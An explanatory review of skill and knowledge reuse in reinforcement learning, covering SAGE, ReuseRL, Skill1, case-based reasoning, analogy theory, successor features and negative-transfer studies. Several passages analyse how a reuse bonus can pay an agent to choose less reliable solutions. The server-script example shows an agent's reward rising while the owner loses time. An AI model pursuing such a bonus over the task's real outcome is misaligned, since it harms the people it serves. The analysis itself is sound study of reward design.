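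The values learned on an old task are a natural choice of potential for a new one. *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward* applies this idea to a robot arm that inserts pegs into holes. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2022) collected 40 demonstrations with a hole shaped like a 0, estimated the value of each state on that task, and used the estimates as the potential for holes shaped like the digits 1 to 4.

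They made two changes to keep the arm close to the demonstrations. They set the value of states outside the demonstrations to zero, since the demonstrations contained no information about them, and they used a higher discount factor on the new task. Along a successful demonstration, each state is worth the old discount factor times the value of the next state, so the shaping reward would be zero if the discount factor stayed the same. With a higher factor, the arm earns a small reward for each step along the old path. For example, if the factor rises from 0.9 to 0.95, a step into a state worth 0.8 earns 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.04.

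The method did better than all the alternatives on the four new shapes. On a real arm, it succeeded in at least 23 of 25 trials with each shape. Its lead over the strongest alternative grew when the researchers also moved the hole by an unknown amount, within a square up to 8 mm wide. These tasks are still similar to the original, and Guo and colleagues report that the benefit shrinks as the tasks become less similar. If the hole were on the other side of the table, the potential would still draw the arm towards the hole's old position, and the theorem would guarantee only that waiting there was not the best policy.

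### SAGE's bonus for using an earlier skill

A more recent method, SAGE, gives language agents a bonus that the theorem does not cover. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, which trains an agent that solves tasks by writing code. The agent saves useful functions, such as one that logs in to Spotify, in a skill library. During training, it attempts two related tasks in a row. It starts the first with an empty library and can use any skills saved from that task in the second.

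Each task has its own reward between 0 and 1, equal to the share of automatic checks that the result passes. To encourage the agent to use old skills, SAGE adds 1 to the second task's reward if the agent completes that task using a skill from the first. To encourage it to write skills worth using, SAGE also adds 1 to the first task's reward if the agent completes both tasks and uses the skill in the second.

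To see what the second task's reward favours, suppose that every attempt simply passes or fails. A fresh solution succeeds with probability f and earns 1 when it does, so its expected reward is f. Reuse succeeds with probability u and earns 2, so its expected reward is 2u. Reuse is therefore the better-paid choice whenever

u > f/2

Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, and a success through reuse earns a bonus of 1 on top. If a fresh attempt succeeds 95% of the time and reuse succeeds 55% of the time, their expected rewards are 0.95 and 1.10. An agent that maximises expected reward would choose reuse and fail nine times as often. More generally, if fresh attempts succeed at rate f and reuse succeeds at rate u, a bonus of b favours reuse whenever u exceeds f/(1 + b). With a bonus of 0.1 and a fresh success rate of 95%, reuse would need to succeed more than about 86% of the time to have the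 higher expected reward.

SAGE builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the agent makes several attempts at a task and training reinforces those that earn more than the group's average and discourages those that earn less. Suppose that in a group of eight, four attempts solve the second task from scratch and all succeed, while four reuse a skill and three succeed. The fresh attempts earn 1 each, the successful reuses earn 2 each and the failed reuse earns 0, so the average is 1.25. All four fresh attempts fall below it, so training makes the agent less likely to solve the task from scratch, even though that approach succeeded more often than reuse.

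The bonus does no harm if the agent can recognise false analogies, because reuse that always fails earns nothing and starting afresh earns more. But it can favour the wrong choice on tasks where reuse works some of the time, or in groups of tasks that the agent cannot tell apart. Suppose that reuse always works on true analogies and never on false ones, and that a fresh attempt succeeds 95% of the time on both. With SAGE's bonus, reusing the skill on every look-alike task earns more reward than starting afresh if more than 47.5% of the tasks are true analogies, so reuse could earn more even if it failed on 52% of them. Without the bonus, more than 95% would have to be true analogies.

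In terms of the 1999 theorem, SAGE gives a higher potential to one ending than to another. An agent that completes the task with an old skill gets 1 more in reward than one that solves it from scratch, and SAGE never subtracts the difference.

A bonus may be reasonable if reuse has benefits that the task reward leaves out, such as saving time or computation. But a bonus of 1 makes one success with an old skill worth as much as two successes without one, and few designers would value saving several steps that highly.

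### Results on AppWorld

Wang and colleagues trained and tested SAGE on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps with 750 tasks. The tasks are grouped into scenarios of three, and the tasks in each scenario have similar instructions. In one scenario, the first task is to message the user's parents and siblings who have no Venmo account, and the second is to do the same for siblings and roommates. A function that finds contacts by relationship works for both.

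Both tasks in every training pair came from the same scenario, so the agent rarely saw tasks that only looked similar. On these pairs, reuse was probably about as reliable as a fresh attempt, and if so, the bonus encouraged a useful habit. But the agent had little opportunity to learn when to reject a skill, although its prompt told it to use one only when confident that it applied.

The agent started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which the researchers first trained on successful examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After SAGE training, it completed 72.0% of the 168 tasks in the standard test and all three tasks in 60.7% of scenarios. A version of the model trained with GRPO but no skill library scored 69.2% and 51.8% on these two measures. SAGE also took fewer steps per task, 12.1 compared with 16.4.

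Without the bonus, but with the paired tasks and the library, the agent completed 69.8% of tasks and 55.4% of scenarios. The bonus added about 2 points on tasks and 5 on scenarios. Rewarding the agent for completing both tasks, whether or not it used an old skill, did not have the same effect (67.9% and 56.6%). The agent trained with SAGE's bonus used skills much more often than the others, but its success rate when it used them was about the same, so there is no clear sign that it had learned to make better choices about reuse.

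The default test also supplied the scenario labels, so the agent saw only skills from the same scenario. A deployed agent would have no such labels and would have to search its library. Wang and colleagues tried three search methods with the trained agent, and also ran it with an empty library, which provides a no-reuse baseline:

| Skills available to the agent | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed | Steps per task |
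|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 |
| From the same scenario, by label | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 |
| From the task with the most similar wording | 72.0% | 60.1% | 12.7 |
| From the task with the closest meaning | 69.6% | 59.5% | 11.8 |
| The five skills that best match the task | 66.3% | 56.0% | 14.5 |

Matching by wording, which counted shared pairs of adjacent words, worked almost as well as using the scenario labels. Instructions from the same AppWorld scenario have nearly the same wording, so the search could largely reconstruct the labels. AppWorld is unusually convenient in this respect. Matching by meaning sometimes retrieved skills from other scenarios, which saved steps but did not improve accuracy.

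The agent completed about 5 percentage points fewer tasks with the five best-matching skills than with no skills, a difference of roughly nine tasks out of 168. This is negative transfer, although the agent completed a slightly higher share of scenarios with the skills. The two methods that searched for similar tasks returned nothing if the best match fell below a threshold, whereas this one kept its top five matches. It also used a different embedding model, so the missing threshold may not be the only cause.

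Even with the right labels, reuse added only 0.6 percentage points to the share of completed tasks. Its main benefits were fewer steps and more consistent success within a scenario. Before any training, the model did slightly worse with the library (30.7%) than without it (34.7%). Wang and colleagues attribute this to inappropriate use of skills, but repeated runs varied by about 3 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

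### ReuseRL's charge for unfamiliar patterns

ReuseRL encourages reuse by taking reward away from successes that do not follow common patterns. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, started from the idea that behaviour generalises better when a few reusable parts can describe it. Their method has three steps:

1. A program replaces each action in a successful attempt with a broad label. In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the labels are explore, take, transport, transform and deliver.
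2. The program builds a dictionary of common sequences. It starts with single labels and joins frequent neighbours into phrases of up to four labels. It keeps a new phrase only if this shortens the total description of the dictionary and the successful attempts.
3. It finds the smallest number of phrases, n, that can describe each success, and subtracts λn/T from the reward. T is the maximum number of steps, and λ sets the size of the charge.

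A success earns 10 before the charge, and λ is also 10, so a success is worth 10 × (1 − n/T) and a failure is worth 0. For example, an agent that has to put a clean ladle on a countertop goes to a drawer, opens it, takes the ladle, carries it to the sink, cleans it, carries it to the countertop and puts it down. That makes seven labels, or four phrases if the dictionary contains "explore, take", "transport, transform" and "transport, deliver". With a limit of 50 steps, the success earns 9.2 with those phrases and 8.6 without them.

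Suppose the familiar solution takes four phrases and succeeds at rate u, while the fresh one takes seven and succeeds at rate f. The reward favours reuse when 9.2u exceeds 8.6f. If f is 0.95, u must be above about 0.89. A familiar solution with a success rate of 0.55 would earn 5.1 on average, well below the fresh solution's 8.2. On short tasks, ReuseRL therefore trades success for familiarity much less readily than SAGE. On long tasks the trade can be just as bad. If the fresh solution takes 25 phrases, it earns only 4.75 on average, so the reward favours the familiar solution with a success rate of 0.55 over the fresh one with a rate of 0.95.

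Xu and colleagues argue that the penalty never discourages completing a task, since it applies only to successes. A success never earns less than a failure, but one that took 50 separate phrases would earn nothing, the same as a failure.

ReuseRL also differs from SAGE in what it encourages the agent to reuse. Heating, cooling and cleaning all have the label "transform", so a familiar phrase specifies the order of the steps but not which appliance to use. An agent that heats an egg when it should cool it may follow a common pattern, but it fails the task and gets no reward.

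The researchers compared ReuseRL with GRPO that rewarded success alone and with a version that charged for every step. They used models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a cooking game and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. The unfamiliar ALFWorld scenes are an out-of-distribution test, meaning that they differ from the training scenes:

| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | Cooking | Countdown |
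|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 84.3% | 79.9% | 75.0% | 68.5% |
| Success minus a charge per step | 96.4% | 91.8% | 64.0% | 77.0% |
| ReuseRL | 97.1% | 93.3% | 81.7% | 80.4% |

The gain of more than 13 points on unfamiliar scenes is the main case for rewarding reuse, but most of it also appeared with the simple penalty per step. ReuseRL's advantage over that penalty was two of the 134 scenes. On Countdown, replacing the meaningful labels with random ones still gave 75.2%, better than rewarding success alone but worse than the penalty per step. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ReuseRL beat the penalty on Countdown by only about 1 point. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from discouraging wasted steps.

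The cooking game provides stronger evidence that patterns matter, and it includes a false analogy. In 260 of the 1,000 test games, the cookbook lists a cooking step for an ingredient that is already cooked. Cooking it again burns it and loses the game. The agent penalised for each step made this mistake in 94% of these games, the agent rewarded for success alone in 12%, and ReuseRL, which is rewarded for reuse, in 1%.

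Xu and colleagues suggest that ReuseRL learned the structure that successful recipes shared, while the agent penalised for each step followed the cookbook literally. The reward formulas do not fully explain the difference, because a burnt meal earns nothing under any of them. The researchers found the trap only after training. The breakdown comes from a single seed per method, so chance in training may have contributed to the difference.

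The same game shows how a reward for common patterns can hurt performance on uncommon tasks. ReuseRL can build its dictionary from a store of up to 256 past successes as well as the current batch. Most successful cooking attempts were on easy recipes, so their patterns dominated the dictionary, and solutions to hard recipes, which mix cutting and cooking, earned less reward. Removing the store raised the agent's success rate on hard games from 9.0% to 18.5%, while its score on easy games stayed at 99.8%. On Countdown, however, removing the store reduced the score from 80.4% to 68.9%, apparently because single batches contained too few successes to reveal stable patterns.

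### Rewarding only the outcome

Other methods from 2026 train agents to use skill libraries without rewarding reuse itself. In *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a completed task earns a reward of 1 whether or not an old skill helped. Reuse then has a higher expected reward than a fresh attempt only if it succeeds more often, so an option with a 0.95 chance of success is favoured over one with a 0.55 chance.

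The agent must still learn which skills to choose. It writes a search query, ranks the skills that the search returns and uses the one it ranks first. Each skill has a score, U, which the method updates after an attempt with outcome r:

new U = (1 − α)U + αr

If α is 0.1, a score of 0.50 rises to 0.55 after a success and falls to 0.45 after a failure. The agent earns credit for ranking skills by score. When it writes a new skill, it earns r minus the highest score among the skills it retrieved. If the best retrieved skill has a score of 0.9, a success earns only 0.1, so the agent gains little by writing a near copy.

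Like MOSAIC's performance condition, these scores measure past success rather than fit to the present task, so the agent would lose ranking credit for preferring the right skill if that skill had a worse record. Skill1 also updates every skill the search returned, including those the agent did not use, so a skill can gain credit for a success it did not contribute to. The reward for completing the task discourages such errors, but the ranking credit does not.

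Skill1 still completed 97.5% of ALFWorld tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 80.9% when Shi and colleagues removed the library. RetroAgent, which rewards skill use and skill writing separately, completed 94.9%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Skill1 scored 82.9% and RetroAgent 82.3%. Removing the ranking credit reduced Skill1's ALFWorld score to 94.0%, so the records were useful on average despite their flaws.

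Two papers from late 2026 also rely on the task's own reward. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2026) gives 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. It gives no reward for retrieving the skill that the trainers expected, because labels for the expected skill are hard to collect at scale and such a reward could stop the agent from finding other skills that work. *G-Skill* (2026) likewise lets its agent consult retrieved skills and leaves the task reward unchanged.

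Rewarding only outcomes removes the incentive to prefer a worse solution, but an agent still cannot learn to recognise false analogies that never occur in training. If every pair of training tasks shares a solution, as nearly all of SAGE's probably did, an agent that reuses skills without checking whether they fit earns full reward, with or without a bonus for reuse. To learn when not to reuse a skill, the agent also needs training tasks on which the familiar solution fails.

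## When does similarity justify reuse?

An agent that reuses an old solution relies on similar problems having similar solutions. Case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program retrieves a stored case and adapts its solution to a new problem, makes this assumption explicit. Most such programs retrieve the most similar case because their designers expect it to be the easiest to adapt.

In *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design* (1994), Smyth and Keane tested that expectation with Déjà Vu, a program that writes control software for vehicles that carry steel coils around a mill. Before choosing a case, Déjà Vu checks which changes it has routines for. Suppose the new job is to move a loaded vehicle at two speeds, and a stored program moves an empty one at a single speed. Déjà Vu looks for one routine to add the second speed and another to add the load. If either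 is missing, it rejects the case, however similar the rest may be. For the remaining cases, it estimates how much work the changes would take, including their side effects. For example, a faster vehicle uses more power and may run out.

An ordinary similarity measure found the most adaptable case for 70% of 45 new problems when the library held 45 cases from one mill layout, but for only 12% when it held 120 cases from eight layouts. Déjà Vu's method found the most adaptable case every time. The similarity measure favoured cases from the same layout because the names of machines and tracks matched exactly, although cases from other layouts were often easier to adapt. The cases it retrieved may still have been usable, but the drop to 12% shows how poorly similarity can predict usefulness once a library becomes varied.

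### Features that settle the answer

Suppose two cars have the same make, model and year, and both are in good condition. If one is worth $3,500, the other probably is too, but if one is red, the other could be any colour. The cars are equally similar in both cases, so the amount of similarity cannot explain why only the inference about value is sound. In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), Davies and Russell explain that the shared features determine a car's value but not its colour.

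They call this kind of knowledge a determination rule. If F is a set of features and G is the property to infer, F determines G when, for any two things x and y,

if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y)

The rule does not specify a price. Someone who knows that these features determine a car's value still has to look up one car's price to learn the other's. A stronger rule, such as "every car of this kind is worth $3,500", would make the old case unnecessary.

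A determination rule can also favour the less similar case. In one of Davies and Russell's examples, a program has to work out Jack's native language. Jack is British, male and six feet tall. Giuseppe is also male and six feet tall, but he is Italian and speaks Italian. Jill is a shorter British woman who speaks English. Given the rule that nationality determines native language (with exceptions such as the Swiss), the program ignores Giuseppe and infers from Jill that Jack speaks English.

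Suppose two corridors are identical except for the direction of the exit, which the agent cannot see from its starting point. The best first step differs between them, so the agent cannot determine it from what it sees. Comparing more shared features, such as the lighting or the floor, would not help. Comparing the exit's position would, but only if the agent could find out where the exit was before choosing its first step.

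Davies and Russell note that a complete specification of a task always determines its solution. But a rule that requires a complete match allows reuse only on tasks the agent has already solved. A more useful rule requires only a few features to match. Suppose each corridor has a symbol at its entrance, and the agent knows that the symbol determines which side the exit is on, but not which side each symbol indicates. If the agent finds the exit on the left in one corridor with a triangle, it is justified in going left in every corridor with a triangle, whatever the colour of the walls.

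The agent still has to learn which features matter. If it has seen ten identical corridors with exits on the left, it cannot tell whether wall colour determines the exit, length does, or neither does. More copies of the same corridor would not help it distinguish the effects of colour and length, but corridors that varied in both could. Davies and Russell largely left the learning of such rules to future work. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) adds uniformity, a statistical counterpart of determination.

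### Plausible analogies without a rule

People often reason well by analogy without a determination rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of meperidine, a synthetic drug that a pharmacologist tested on mice in 1934. The drug made their tails curl into an S, which he had seen only with morphine, so he guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects. Later tests showed that it was an effective painkiller. He had no rule covering every feature that determines how a drug works, and establishing one would have been at least as hard as justifying the analogy.

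The number of similarities between two tasks is a poor guide to whether reuse is justified. John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 0.9 probability that they share a further one. But that figure depends on how one counts properties. Two corridors with the same brickwork share one property, or 500 if each brick counts separately. Some shared features even weaken an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. This analogy gives better support for life on the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than on Mars today, even though Mars today is more like Antarctica, because cold hinders life. Such cases are also a problem for structure-mapping theory, which favours the more systematic match.

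The philosopher Paul Bartha starts from the reason the old solution worked. His articulation model (2010) requires a clear connection, in the old case, between the shared features and the property to be inferred. It also requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference in a feature on which it depends. Bartha defends the model with the principle that if two problems might be the same in the respects that matter, they might have the same solution, which he treats as a form of symmetry.

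In the old corridors, going left worked because the exit was on the left. The critical feature is the exit's position, not the wall colour. If the agent has no information about where the exit is in a new corridor, going left is a plausible guess. If a sign marks the exit on the right, the analogy fails, however many other features match.

Bartha uses "plausible" to mean worth investigating, and his model does not provide a probability. That may be enough for a robot that can retrace its steps, but not for one about to do something irreversible. The encyclopedia also raises the worry that the model is too vague or too permissive. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* objects that Bartha is unclear about whether the conclusion depends on the old case. It also objects that determination rules reduce analogy to deduction.

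### How much reuse can cost when only the rewards change

For some kinds of task, mathematicians can put a limit on the loss from reuse. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks in which actions always have the same effects and only the rewards differ. They write the reward for each step as a weighted sum:

reward = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

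The features φ describe what happened in the step, such as whether the agent picked up food or water. The weights w give the value of each feature in the current task, so a new task is a new set of weights.

For each old policy, the agent learns successor features, the expected discounted totals of each feature if it takes a given action and then follows that policy. Multiplying them by the new weights gives the old policy's value on the new task without further practice. In each state, the agent then takes the action with the highest value under any of its old policies, a procedure called generalised policy improvement. If the values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well on the new task as every old policy. It can also beat them all by following different policies in different states.

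A further theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible one:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φmax × d + ε)

- The loss is the best achievable total reward on the new task minus the total that the combined policy earns, from any state and first action.
- γ is the discount factor.
- φmax is the greatest length of the feature vector for any state and action, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared features.
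- d is the distance between the new task's weights and those of the closest old task, measured in the same way.
- ε is the largest error in the estimated values of the old policies on the new task.

Suppose the agent can pick up one unit of food or water per step, so φmax is 1. The discount factor is 0.9 and the value estimates are exact. In an old task, food was worth 1 and water 0.5. In the new task, food is still worth 1 but water is worth 0.52. The distance between the tasks is 0.02, so the loss is at most 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. If food is available at every step, the best total is 10, and the agent will earn at least 9.6.

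The bound gives no useful information about the two corridors. If the features are "reached the left end" and "reached the right end", the weights are (1, 0) in the old corridor and (0, 1) in the new one. The distance between them is about 1.41, so the bound limits the loss to 28.3. But the exit is worth only 1, so no policy could lose more than 1. Even with a discount factor of 0, the bound would be 2.8.

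The agent also needs to know the new weights. Barreto and colleagues estimate them from the rewards the agent receives, but an agent that has not reached either end of the corridor has received none. If it assumes the old weights, the distance between the two tasks appears to be zero. The mistake then becomes part of ε, which the agent cannot measure without knowing the true values. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, a later paper by Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), measures the difference between two tasks by the largest gap in reward for any state and action. For the corridors that gap is 1, the maximum possible when rewards run from 0 to 1.

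The method worked well where its assumptions were reasonable. On 250 navigation tasks in the same four rooms, each with new rewards for three kinds of object, its average return was more than double that of a version of probabilistic policy reuse. Negative transfer is still possible, because the guarantee about old policies covers only the agent's performance before it starts learning the new task. An agent learning from scratch could later overtake one that began with a poor policy.

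### Using a task distance to avoid harm

Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, use old tasks to work out which actions cannot be the best. Their method builds on RMax, an algorithm that explores by optimism. Until RMax has tried an action often enough, it assumes that the action earns the highest possible total, which is 1/(1 − γ) if rewards are at most 1. An old task can lower this ceiling, because

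value on the new task ≤ value on the old task + distance between the tasks

The distance is specific to each state and action. It counts differences in the reward and in the next state, plus discounted differences further along. The method has four steps:

1. For anything the agent has not yet learned about the tasks, it assumes the largest difference that could exist.
2. It calculates a ceiling for each action from every old task, and keeps the lowest of these and the RMax ceiling.
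3. It takes the action with the highest ceiling.
4. Once it has tried an action often enough (ten times in the experiments), it uses the measured rewards and outcomes and recalculates the ceilings.

If an old task is too different, its ceiling is higher than the one from RMax and has no effect. The agent then learns the new task from scratch.

Before the agent has explored the new task, transfer depends on a limit, D, on how much two tasks can differ at any one action. Differences can add up over later steps, so the initial distance between the tasks is D/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and D is 0.1, the distance is 1, and an action worth 2 in the old task can be worth at most 3 in the new one, instead of 10 without transfer. If D is 1, the distance is 10, and the old task doesn't lower the ceiling for any action. The two corridors differ by 1 in the reward for reaching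 the left end, so a correct D must be at least 1. The agent would therefore explore the eleventh corridor as if it had no past experience.

Setting D too low removes this protection. Suppose the designer sets it to 0.05, and the corridor also has a middle door worth 0.7 in both tasks. Going right earned nothing in the old corridor, so the ceiling on its value in the new one is 0.5, although its true value is 1. The agent tries left, finds nothing, settles for the middle door and never tries the right.

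The agent can instead estimate D from the tasks it has seen, but those must include the unusual ones. Lecarpentier and colleagues give a formula for how many tasks are enough. If even the rarest task appears 5% of the time, the agent needs 72 tasks to be 95% sure that its estimate for a given action is not too low, so ten corridors would be far too few.

The guarantee also requires all tasks to have the same states and actions, and it holds only with high probability. It ensures that the agent needs no more samples in the worst case than RMax would. RMax explores very thoroughly, so another algorithm that learns from scratch might still be faster. Calculation time is also a constraint, since it grows with the cube of the number of states.

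In experiments with 15 tasks on an 11-by-11 grid, the method never did worse than RMax and did better from the second task on. The rewards and the chance of slipping varied, but the goals were always the same three cells in the upper-right corner, so the experiments did not test a change in the direction of the goal.

### Tasks that the agent cannot tell apart

Lecarpentier and colleagues also describe two tasks that begin with the same long passage to a junction. The reward is up from the junction in the old task and down from it in the new one. An earlier method copies the values of the best-matching old states, so in the new task its agent heads for the junction and then goes up. The longer the passage, the longer the agent may take to correct the mistake.

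No rule for reuse can get the first turn right in both tasks if nothing before the junction distinguishes them. The proof has four steps:

1. The agent starts each task with the same memories and the same observation. A rule that uses only this information chooses the same action in both.
2. Before the junction, the same action has the same result in both tasks. The agent's record therefore remains identical after one step, after two, and so on.
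3. At the junction, the rule has the same record to work with in both tasks. If it reuses the old turn in one, it reuses it in the other.
4. The old turn is right in one task and wrong in the other, so the rule makes a mistake in one of them.

Choosing at random does not avoid the problem. If the agent reuses the old turn with probability p, it errs with probability p in the new task and 1 − p in the old one. The two error probabilities add up to 1, so no rule can be right more than half the time in both tasks.

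A better similarity measure cannot change this result, because it would use the same record. The agent needs either an observation that differs between the tasks, such as a look down each branch, or knowledge of how often each task occurs. The two mathematical guarantees are consistent with this limit. The successor-feature method needs the new task's weights, which differ between the two tasks. The Lipschitz method, with a correct D, explores in both tasks and gives up the quick gain that reuse would have brought in the familiar one.

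### Weighing the gain against the loss

When an agent cannot tell a good match from a false one, it can still decide whether reuse is worthwhile on average. Let q be the probability that a task that looks familiar is a false match. Let g be the gain from good reuse and l the loss from bad reuse, both compared with starting afresh. Reuse changes the average result by (1 − q)g − ql, so it pays only if

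(1 − q)g > ql

which is the same as q < g/(g + l). If the gain and loss are equal, reuse pays as long as fewer than half of the matches are false.

Suppose an agent can clean up a server with a saved script. If the script fits the task, reusing it saves 10 minutes. If not, the script deletes files that take 50 hours, or 3,000 minutes, to restore. Reuse then saves time on average only if q, the probability that the script doesn't fit, is below 10/3,010, or about 1 in 300. An agent whose matches are right 99% of the time saves an average of 9.9 minutes per task from correct matches but loses 30 from false ones, a net loss of about 20 minutes. With a one-minute check that caught every false match, it would instead save an average of 8.9 minutes per task.

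If the agent earned a bonus worth 30 minutes for each successful reuse, its average reward for using the script without a check would be positive (39.6 − 30 = 9.6), but the server's owner would still lose about 20 minutes per task.

The agent also has to estimate q, and a short run of successes is weak evidence about it. Even if a quarter of familiar-looking tasks were false matches, an agent would get ten good matches in a row about 6% of the time. If only 1 match in 301 were false, a run of successes would have to be about 865 tasks long to be equally unlikely.

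## How often does earlier learning harm reinforcement learners?

Published results for reinforcement learners on simulated robot tasks range from harm in one pair of tasks out of 100 to an average loss equivalent to more than half the tasks in a sequence. The experiments used different tasks, algorithms and definitions of harm, and few tested whether the harm arose because tasks only looked similar.

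### Failure on tasks that are easy from scratch

Some of the strongest evidence of harm comes from a simulated robot arm. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues trained agents on Meta-World, a collection of manipulation tasks, in *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025; first released in 2024 as *Reset & Distill*). They used two standard algorithms, SAC (soft actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Both train an actor, the network that chooses actions, and a critic, the network that estimates future reward. SAC also stores past experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly.

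Each agent trained on three tasks in order, sweep-into, push-wall and window-close, for 3 million steps each. The researchers used fine-tuning, meaning training continued on the next task with every weight free to change. Agents that started from scratch learned both push-wall and window-close well. After sweep-into, neither algorithm learned push-wall at all. Nothing in the training protected the old skill, so efforts to preserve it cannot explain the failure.

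A network can also lose its general ability to learn, a fault known as loss of plasticity. Ahn and colleagues checked four proposed signs of it, and the signs disagreed. Many neurons were inactive and the network's features had little variety, which suggested a loss, but the other two measurements pointed the other way. They then tried four remedies:

- ReDo resets inactive neurons.
- InFeR preserves the variety of the features.
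- CReLU changes the function that each neuron computes, to keep the training signal from fading.
- Wasserstein regularisation keeps the weights close to the distribution they had at the start.

No remedy brought success on push-wall close to that of agents trained from scratch. But the fine-tuned agents then did much better on window-close. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the harm depends on which task came before. The recovery suggests this but doesn't prove it, because window-close may be easy enough for a damaged network to learn.

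Another test, with SAC, gives better evidence that the old knowledge itself interfered with learning. The researchers adapted Progress & Compress, a method that stores old skills in one network and learns new ones in another. An optional adaptor feeds features from the first network into the second. Agents learned push-wall only when the researchers reset the second network and removed the adaptor. A newly reset network has lost no plasticity, so its failure with the adaptor suggests that the old features were harmful, although the extra connections may also have made training harder.

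To see how common negative transfer was, Ahn and colleagues chose 24 tasks that agents could learn from scratch and sorted them into eight groups by the first word of their names. They ran 780 two-task experiments, covering 39 pairings of groups with ten random seeds and both algorithms, PPO and SAC. Negative transfer was generally worse with PPO. With SAC, the Plate tasks rarely made the next task harder to learn or became harder to learn themselves, while the Sweep tasks did both. The Push tasks did little harm when they came first but were often harder to learn when they came second. Negative transfer was also frequent in 24 pairs of tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another benchmark.

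This design can reveal harm but hardly any benefit. If an agent already succeeds almost every time when trained from scratch, earlier experience cannot raise its success rate much. It might speed up learning, but comparing success rates at the end of training would not show that.

### Reset and Distill

Ahn and colleagues' own remedy, Reset and Distill, avoids reuse while an agent learns a new task. For each task, it works as follows:

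1. A temporary actor and critic start with random weights and learn the task from scratch.
2. The trained actor generates a large set of examples, a million in the main experiments, that pair states with its action probabilities.
3. A permanent actor learns to imitate these examples. It also rehearses a small sample from every earlier task.
4. The method saves 10,000 of the new examples for later rehearsal, then resets the temporary networks.

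The permanent actor minimises

loss = Σ KL(new expert ‖ permanent actor) + Σ KL(permanent actor ‖ old experts)

The first sum runs over new examples and the second over saved ones. KL divergence measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical.

The researchers tested the method on sequences of eight tasks. They built the Easy sequence from pairs that had shown no negative transfer and the Hard sequence so that six of its seven transitions were between pairs that had. The Random sequence used eight randomly chosen tasks in shuffled order. One rival was ClonEx, which Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues introduced in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It keeps the weights from the last task and rehearses old behaviour to prevent forgetting. With SAC, it also explores new tasks with old policies. The table gives the average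 success rate just after learning each task, minus the rate from scratch:

| Method | Easy, SAC | Easy, PPO | Hard, SAC | Hard, PPO | Random, SAC | Random, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.62 | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| ClonEx | −0.06 | −0.43 | −0.51 | −0.61 | −0.28 | −0.44 |
| ClonEx with CReLU | −0.20 | −0.33 | −0.56 | −0.61 | −0.21 | −0.28 |
| ClonEx with InFeR | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.50 | −0.46 | −0.23 | −0.29 |
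| Reset and Distill | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

A score of −0.50 is equivalent to completely losing four tasks out of eight. The Random sequence is a better guide to the usual rate than the Hard one, which the researchers built from task pairs they knew to be harmful. On the Random sequence, fine-tuning lost the equivalent of about 1.5 tasks with SAC and 3.4 with PPO. InFeR removed most of PPO's loss on the Easy sequence but little of it on the Hard one.

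ClonEx forgot almost nothing, with an average drop of at most 0.04 on tasks it had learned, so its low scores came from tasks it never learned. Reset and Distill forgot about as little. Its transfer score is near zero by design because it learns each task from scratch, as the no-reuse baseline does. Its lead over the other methods therefore measures how much reusing earlier learning lowered their performance.

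The main drawback of Reset and Distill, which Ahn and colleagues acknowledge, is that experience never makes a new task easier. Training on eight tasks takes 24 million steps, however similar the tasks are. The method also has to generate examples and train the permanent actor. Success fell with fewer examples, but cutting the saved sample from 10,000 to 1,000 per task made no noticeable difference. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a less drastic approach that considers three starting points for each task: the previous learner, a policy that combines earlier knowledge, and random weights.

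### Which parts of an agent transfer well

Wołczyk and colleagues had got much better results with SAC on Continual World, the benchmark on which AMSC scored −1.21. They trained agents on all 100 ordered pairs of the benchmark's ten tasks, including each task followed by itself. In each experiment, the agent kept its actor, its critic, its way of exploring or some combination of these from the first task. SAC normally takes random actions for the first 10,000 steps of a task, but when the agent kept its way of exploring, the policy from the first task chose those actions instead.

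The researchers counted a pair as helped or harmed only if the 90% confidence interval for its forward-transfer score excluded zero:

| What the agent kept | Forward transfer | Pairs helped | Pairs harmed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 0.06 | 30 | 5 | 65 |
| Exploration | 0.09 | 28 | 9 | 63 |
| Critic | 0.20 | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| All three | 0.35 | 70 | 1 | 29 |
| Critic, with only its output layer trainable | −1.29 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

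Of the three parts, the critic contributed the most, and their benefits were roughly additive. The last row shows that old knowledge has to remain adjustable. In the main experiments, each task had its own output layer. When all tasks shared the critic's output layer instead, the number of harmed pairs rose from 5 to 19.

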